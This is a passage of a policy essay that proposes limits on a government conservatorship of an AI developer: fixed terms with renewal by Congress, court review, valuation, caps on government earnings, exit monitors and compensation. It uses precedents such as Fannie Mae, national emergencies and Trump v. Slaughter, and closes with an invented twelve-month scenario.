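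The 2008 law on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set no end date for their conservatorships, and the German ministry that created the Rosneft trusteeship could renew it by itself. If control of an AI developer instead expired unless Congress renewed it by joint resolution, either chamber could end control by not passing the resolution. A joint resolution needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

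The term should count calendar days, as Representative Chip Roy's *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026) does for national emergencies. A rival bill in Congress counts 20 days on which the chambers are in session, which could take months if they seldom met. The ban on repeat appointments is meant to stop the government from restarting the term, as presidents can do by replacing an old emergency with a new one. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists an emergency declared in 2000 over Russian uranium. It expired in 2013, but by then a new emergency was protecting the same property.

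The main drawback of a fixed term is that defiant managers can wait it out. Suppliers may also refuse to sign contracts that run past its end date, as Rosneft Deutschland's contractors reportedly did before a sanctions deadline.

**Default at expiry.** When appointing the conservator, the judge states what will happen once the conservator's powers end. A solvent company returns to its owners. An insolvent company goes to a receiver, who has 90 days to sell it and closes it if no suitable buyer appears.

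People can ignore a deadline if missing it has no consequence. According to the Brennan Center's list of national emergencies, one over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late. Presidents have kept renewing it since.

The judge would have to choose the default when everyone knows least about the company. Returning the company could also reward the managers who caused the takeover. The judge should therefore be able to bar particular people from coming back, and to order a sale instead of a return if the company becomes insolvent. Neither power would let the judge prolong the conservatorship.

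### Value and money

> **Inventory and valuation.** Within 14 days, an accountant and a technical examiner whom the judge selects record the company's assets, staff and debts. They also estimate a range for what the company was worth on the day before the appointment. The conservator needs the judge's consent to change accounting methods.

The rule on accounting is based on the experience of Fannie and Freddie. *The Ghost of Nightmare Past, Present, and Future*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Steers Center, attributes much of their early borrowing to accounting choices rather than operating losses. Under the conservator's direction, the companies wrote down tax assets and set aside large reserves for future defaults. This caution was defensible during a housing crash, but it wiped out their capital on paper, so they had to draw more money from the Treasury.

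No valuation will be very reliable. Fannie and Freddie publish accounts and have traded shares, yet the U.S. Treasury's *Note 7. Investments in Government-Sponsored Enterprises* (2026) reports a value of $142 billion for a $223 billion preferred claim on Fannie and $154 billion for a $137 billion claim on Freddie. An AI developer's value changes faster and depends more on guesses about the future. The inventory is harder to dispute than the price.

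> **Limit on the government's earnings.** The government may recover its costs and loans, with interest at a rate the judge approves on the first day. Every payment above the interest reduces the loan. Government agencies pay the public price for the company's models, and any surplus stays in the company.

Under this rule, a government that lent $10 billion for a year at 7 percent would get back $10.7 billion, however valuable the company became. The net worth sweep had no such limit. The Steers Center cites a deposition in which a senior official at the conservator described the period that followed as a "golden era" for the two companies, which suggests that the agencies expected the profits.

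The rule about model prices matters because officials running an AI developer may want its models more than its cash. If they could use the models for free, they would have a reason to stay in control even if they earned no money.

Taxpayers could fairly object that they would bear the risk of a rescue without sharing in the recovery. Most of the government's gain on AIG came from the kind of shares this term would forbid. A higher interest rate could compensate taxpayers for some of the risk, but not for all of it if the company fails. Congress might let the government take shares in an insolvent developer if it also required the government to sell them by a fixed date.

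### Changes that outlast control

> **The conservator may not make irreversible changes on its own.** It needs the judge's consent to merge the company, sell a main business, change the owners' voting rights, publish or delete model weights, or move the weights to government computers. Any contract the conservator signs between the company and a government agency ends when the conservator's powers end.

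The conservator of Fannie and Freddie merged the markets for their securities, and nobody has written down how to separate them again. The *ARTICLE ONE Act* would end every contract made under an emergency power. At an AI developer, a rule that broad would deter cloud companies from supplying it, so ordinary suppliers' contracts should remain in force.

Deleting a dangerous model may be the safest option, but it can't be undone. Keeping a sealed copy preserves the owners' property, but the copy could be stolen. The judge would have to weigh these risks with technical advice, perhaps within hours. Failing to act can also be irreversible, since a developer that stops training can't recover the lost months.

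### Outsiders who can check

> **Court review.** The company's former directors may challenge the appointment within 30 days, at the company's expense. The judge hears evidence and rules within 21 days, and reviews the case after every extension. The government must prove that the trigger was met and that the problem continues.

Judges could do little for the shareholders of Fannie and Freddie because the 2008 law barred them from interfering with the conservator. Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, a judge has only 24 hours to decide whether the government may appoint a receiver. If the former directors have their own right to sue, the conservator can't use its control of the company's lawyers to block a challenge.

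Judges may still defer to the government. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) observes that courts often treat the declaration of an emergency as a political question that isn't theirs to decide. Some emergency powers require only a declaration, so a judge has no facts to check. A trigger based on disobedience is easier to review. Diamond also wants judges to hold evidentiary hearings and look for pretexts when an administration has a record of misusing emergencies. One judge has found that the president's grounds for taking control of National Guard troops in Oregon were "simply untethered to facts".

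> **Public reports.** Every 60 days, the conservator publishes its spending, the number of staff who have left, each agency's use of the company's models, and the date it expects to leave. The judge and the leaders of both parties in Congress receive anything that must stay secret.

President Trump renewed his national energy emergency in January 2026 without further explanation, according to Diamond. The *ARTICLE ONE Act* would require public reports and an estimate of how long an emergency will last, but it would let a president say instead that no reasonable estimate is possible. A conservator should have to give a date and explain any change since the last report. The conservator's reports would help rivals see when the company was losing people and make job offers. Publishing totals after a 60-day delay would reduce the damage.

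> An **exit monitor** from outside the executive branch reports every 60 days on whether the original problem continues and what is delaying the exit. The monitor may see every record but may not run the company. The former directors may use the reports to ask the judge to enforce these terms. If nobody can do the monitor's job for 30 days, the conservator's powers end.

A conservator has reasons to keep control, or may be too busy to end it. Volkova (2026), in *Pulte's new intelligence role clouds FHFA agenda*, reported that mortgage experts worried about the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) being too busy when he took on an intelligence role. A monitor whose only job is to track progress toward ending control would at least notice the delay, but officials can ignore a monitor who can only write reports.

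### Compensation for a temporary taking

Owners can ask the Court of Federal Claims for compensation under the Fifth Amendment, even after government control ends. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken a coal mine when it seized and ran it to avoid a strike, and had to cover some of the mine's losses. *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) is closer to an AI developer's situation. The Army had occupied a laundry for several years, and the Court held that the owner could be paid for customers lost during that time, as well as for rent.

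The government would have two good replies to a takings claim. First, a lawful order to suspend a dangerous model is regulation, for which owners often receive no compensation. Second, the Federal Circuit rejected takings claims over the net worth sweep in 2022, partly because Fannie and Freddie had no right to exclude their conservator from their property. An AI developer founded before any conservatorship law existed could argue that it never accepted that limit on its property rights.

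### Routine renewal

Congress has tried before to make itself reconsider emergencies. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider whether an emergency should end. During the debate, Representative Romano Mazzoli said that members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips periodically" with the problem.

Congress has rarely reviewed or ended national emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) describes two reviews of an Iran emergency by a Senate committee in 1979–1980 and reports no public record of another such review until the Congress of 2005–2006. By February 2025, members had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies. Only one, which ended the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, had become law.

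Presidents renew national emergencies every year by issuing a short notice. The oldest dates from November 1979. There were 34 in force in 2019 (Federation of American Scientists, 2019) and 48 by early 2026 (The Preamble, *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*).

Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to end a national emergency if the president objects. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end one without the president's signature, but in 1983 the Supreme Court held such "legislative vetoes" unconstitutional, so a president can now veto the resolution. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's border emergency, but he vetoed the resolution and they failed to override him.

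Under the draft fixed term, a veto or inaction by Congress would end control instead of prolonging it. The *ARTICLE ONE Act* would also make many emergencies end by default, and it would stop a minority from blocking a vote to extend them. Committees would have 10 days to consider the resolution, and debate would be limited to 10 hours in the Senate and two in the House. An earlier version had 18 Republican cosponsors in the Senate in 2019, but Congress has not passed the bill.

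Reversing the default doesn't help against a majority that wants to keep control, and an unpopular AI company would have few defenders. But a vote that members can't avoid can go against the president. PolicyRisk records that on February 10, 2026, the House rejected, by 214 votes to 217, a proposal to keep members from forcing votes until July 31 on ending several of Trump's emergencies. The next day it passed *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025* (2026), which would have ended the emergency behind tariffs on Canada. The Cato Institute noted that the majority was too small to override a veto, but under the draft term the same members could have ended a conservatorship.

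Each extension should also have to include money to pay the owners for the next 180 days, so that members see the price when they vote.

### A company that is still dangerous

If state control ended on a fixed date, a developer could return to its owners while its model was still dangerous. As with a rescue loan, the best protection is a regulator whose orders remain in force after state control ends. Congress would have to create that regulator before the conservator's term ran out. If the regulator ordered a model suspended, a custodian could keep the weights until a judge lifted the order.

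An order against one model won't help if the managers intend to build another like it. The judge could bar those managers, and inspectors could stay on site. If those measures seem inadequate, the government can ask Congress for another 180 days or buy the company openly.

Congress could well fail to act because of an unrelated dispute. The *ARTICLE ONE Act* delays its deadline if an attack or other emergency physically prevents Congress from meeting, and a conservatorship law could copy that. The law shouldn't make an exception for ordinary deadlock, which kept Fannie and Freddie under government control for eighteen years. After six months with the company's records, officials should be able to persuade a majority if the evidence is good.

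### Independence from the president

After *Collins* let the president fire the single head of the FHFA, officials on multimember commissions still seemed to have some protection. The Supreme Court removed most of it on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a 6–3 decision that overruled a 1935 precedent and struck down limits on the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission.

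According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Supreme Court's majority held that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". Running a private AI developer under an act of Congress fits that description almost exactly, so courts would probably strike down a rule that the president may fire the conservator only for good cause. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld such a rule for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

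Congress can still require Senate confirmation of board members, a quorum, and a supermajority for important decisions. A president could respond by firing the members who disagree. At most agencies, this would only leave the board unable to act. In a conservatorship, the law could make the government's control end when that happens. The similar clause about the exit monitor exists for the same reason.

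A court-appointed conservator would be more independent of the president. A receiver who enforces a judge's order against one company works for the court, and *Slaughter* was not about courts. But the decision left open whether the president can directly remove lower-ranking officers whom a judge or department head appointed. The conservator is probably safer from removal if the job closely resembles an ordinary receivership. The Justice Department would still bring the case, so the judge should have to approve any settlement.

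The monitor has a somewhat better chance because the job is only to report. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts accepted that Congress can create some offices that carry no executive power, but his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve. Congress could avoid the question by giving the job to its own audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president can't fire. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that the agency's head may not execute laws, so the draft lets the former directors, rather than the monitor, go to court.

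A president would also have to sign these limits into law, or Congress would have to override a veto. The best time to get a signature is when the president wants the power to appoint a conservator and can get it only in the same bill.

### Twelve months under the terms

Suppose, as an invented example, that Congress has enacted all of this and a solvent developer keeps using a model after a judge has upheld an order to suspend it. On January 1 the judge appoints a conservator, bars three managers from the company, and makes returning the company to its owners the default. The examiners value the company at $80 billion to $120 billion.

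| Month | What happens | Term at work | How someone could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examiners record the company's assets, staff and debts | Inventory and valuation | An employee hides a copy of the weights |
| 2 | The former directors challenge the appointment and lose | Court review | Officials keep the main evidence secret, so the directors can't answer it |
| 3 | The conservator publishes its first report and expects to leave in June | Public reports | It labels most agency uses secret |
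| 4 | An intelligence agency asks for free use of the best model | Limit on earnings | It buys access through a contractor at a hidden discount |
| 5 | The judge refuses to let the conservator move the weights to a government data center | No irreversible changes | The conservator moves the backups, then the security staff, then the login system |
| 6 | Congress extends control and votes $4 billion for the owners | Fixed term | Leaders put the extension in a spending bill and waive the rule against this |
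| 7 | The judge finds that the model is still unsafe | Court review | Officials redefine the problem as the company's "culture" |
| 8 | A report finds that the conservator has not started planning the handover | Exit monitor | The conservator answers requests late, with thousands of irrelevant pages |
| 9 | The company repays a government loan and keeps its surplus | Limit on earnings | Congress adds a "safety fee" to pay for an unrelated program |
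| 10 | A computing contract is due for renewal | No irreversible changes | The conservator lets it lapse and says that it changed nothing |
| 11 | Officials find a second dangerous model and ask for a new conservator | Fixed term | They describe it as a new event |
| 12 | Neither chamber votes, and the directors return; a custodian keeps the suspended model | Default at expiry | An official threatens export restrictions unless the directors keep the conservator as chief executive |

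Better drafting would stop some of these evasions. The law could treat a series of small moves as one change and count the loss of any inventoried contract as a change. The second model is harder to address, because if it is truly dangerous, it would be foolish to refuse a new conservator just because officials have already had one. The judge should ask whether the company has disobeyed a new order, since finding another risky model isn't disobedience.

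The threat in month 12 is the hardest to prevent because the official uses a different law. Congress could void any agreement that gives the government influence over the company in the year after an exit, unless a judge approves it. But directors who fear losing the company's main product might comply without signing anything.

The owners then claim compensation. Compared with its rivals, the company appears to have lost $30 billion in value. The examiners attribute $18 billion of this to the lawful suspension of the model, which would have happened without a takeover. Congress has already paid $4 billion of the remaining $12 billion, so the owners sue for $8 billion. The high and low ends of the first valuation were $40 billion apart, five times the amount in dispute, and the lawsuit could easily last longer than the conservatorship.
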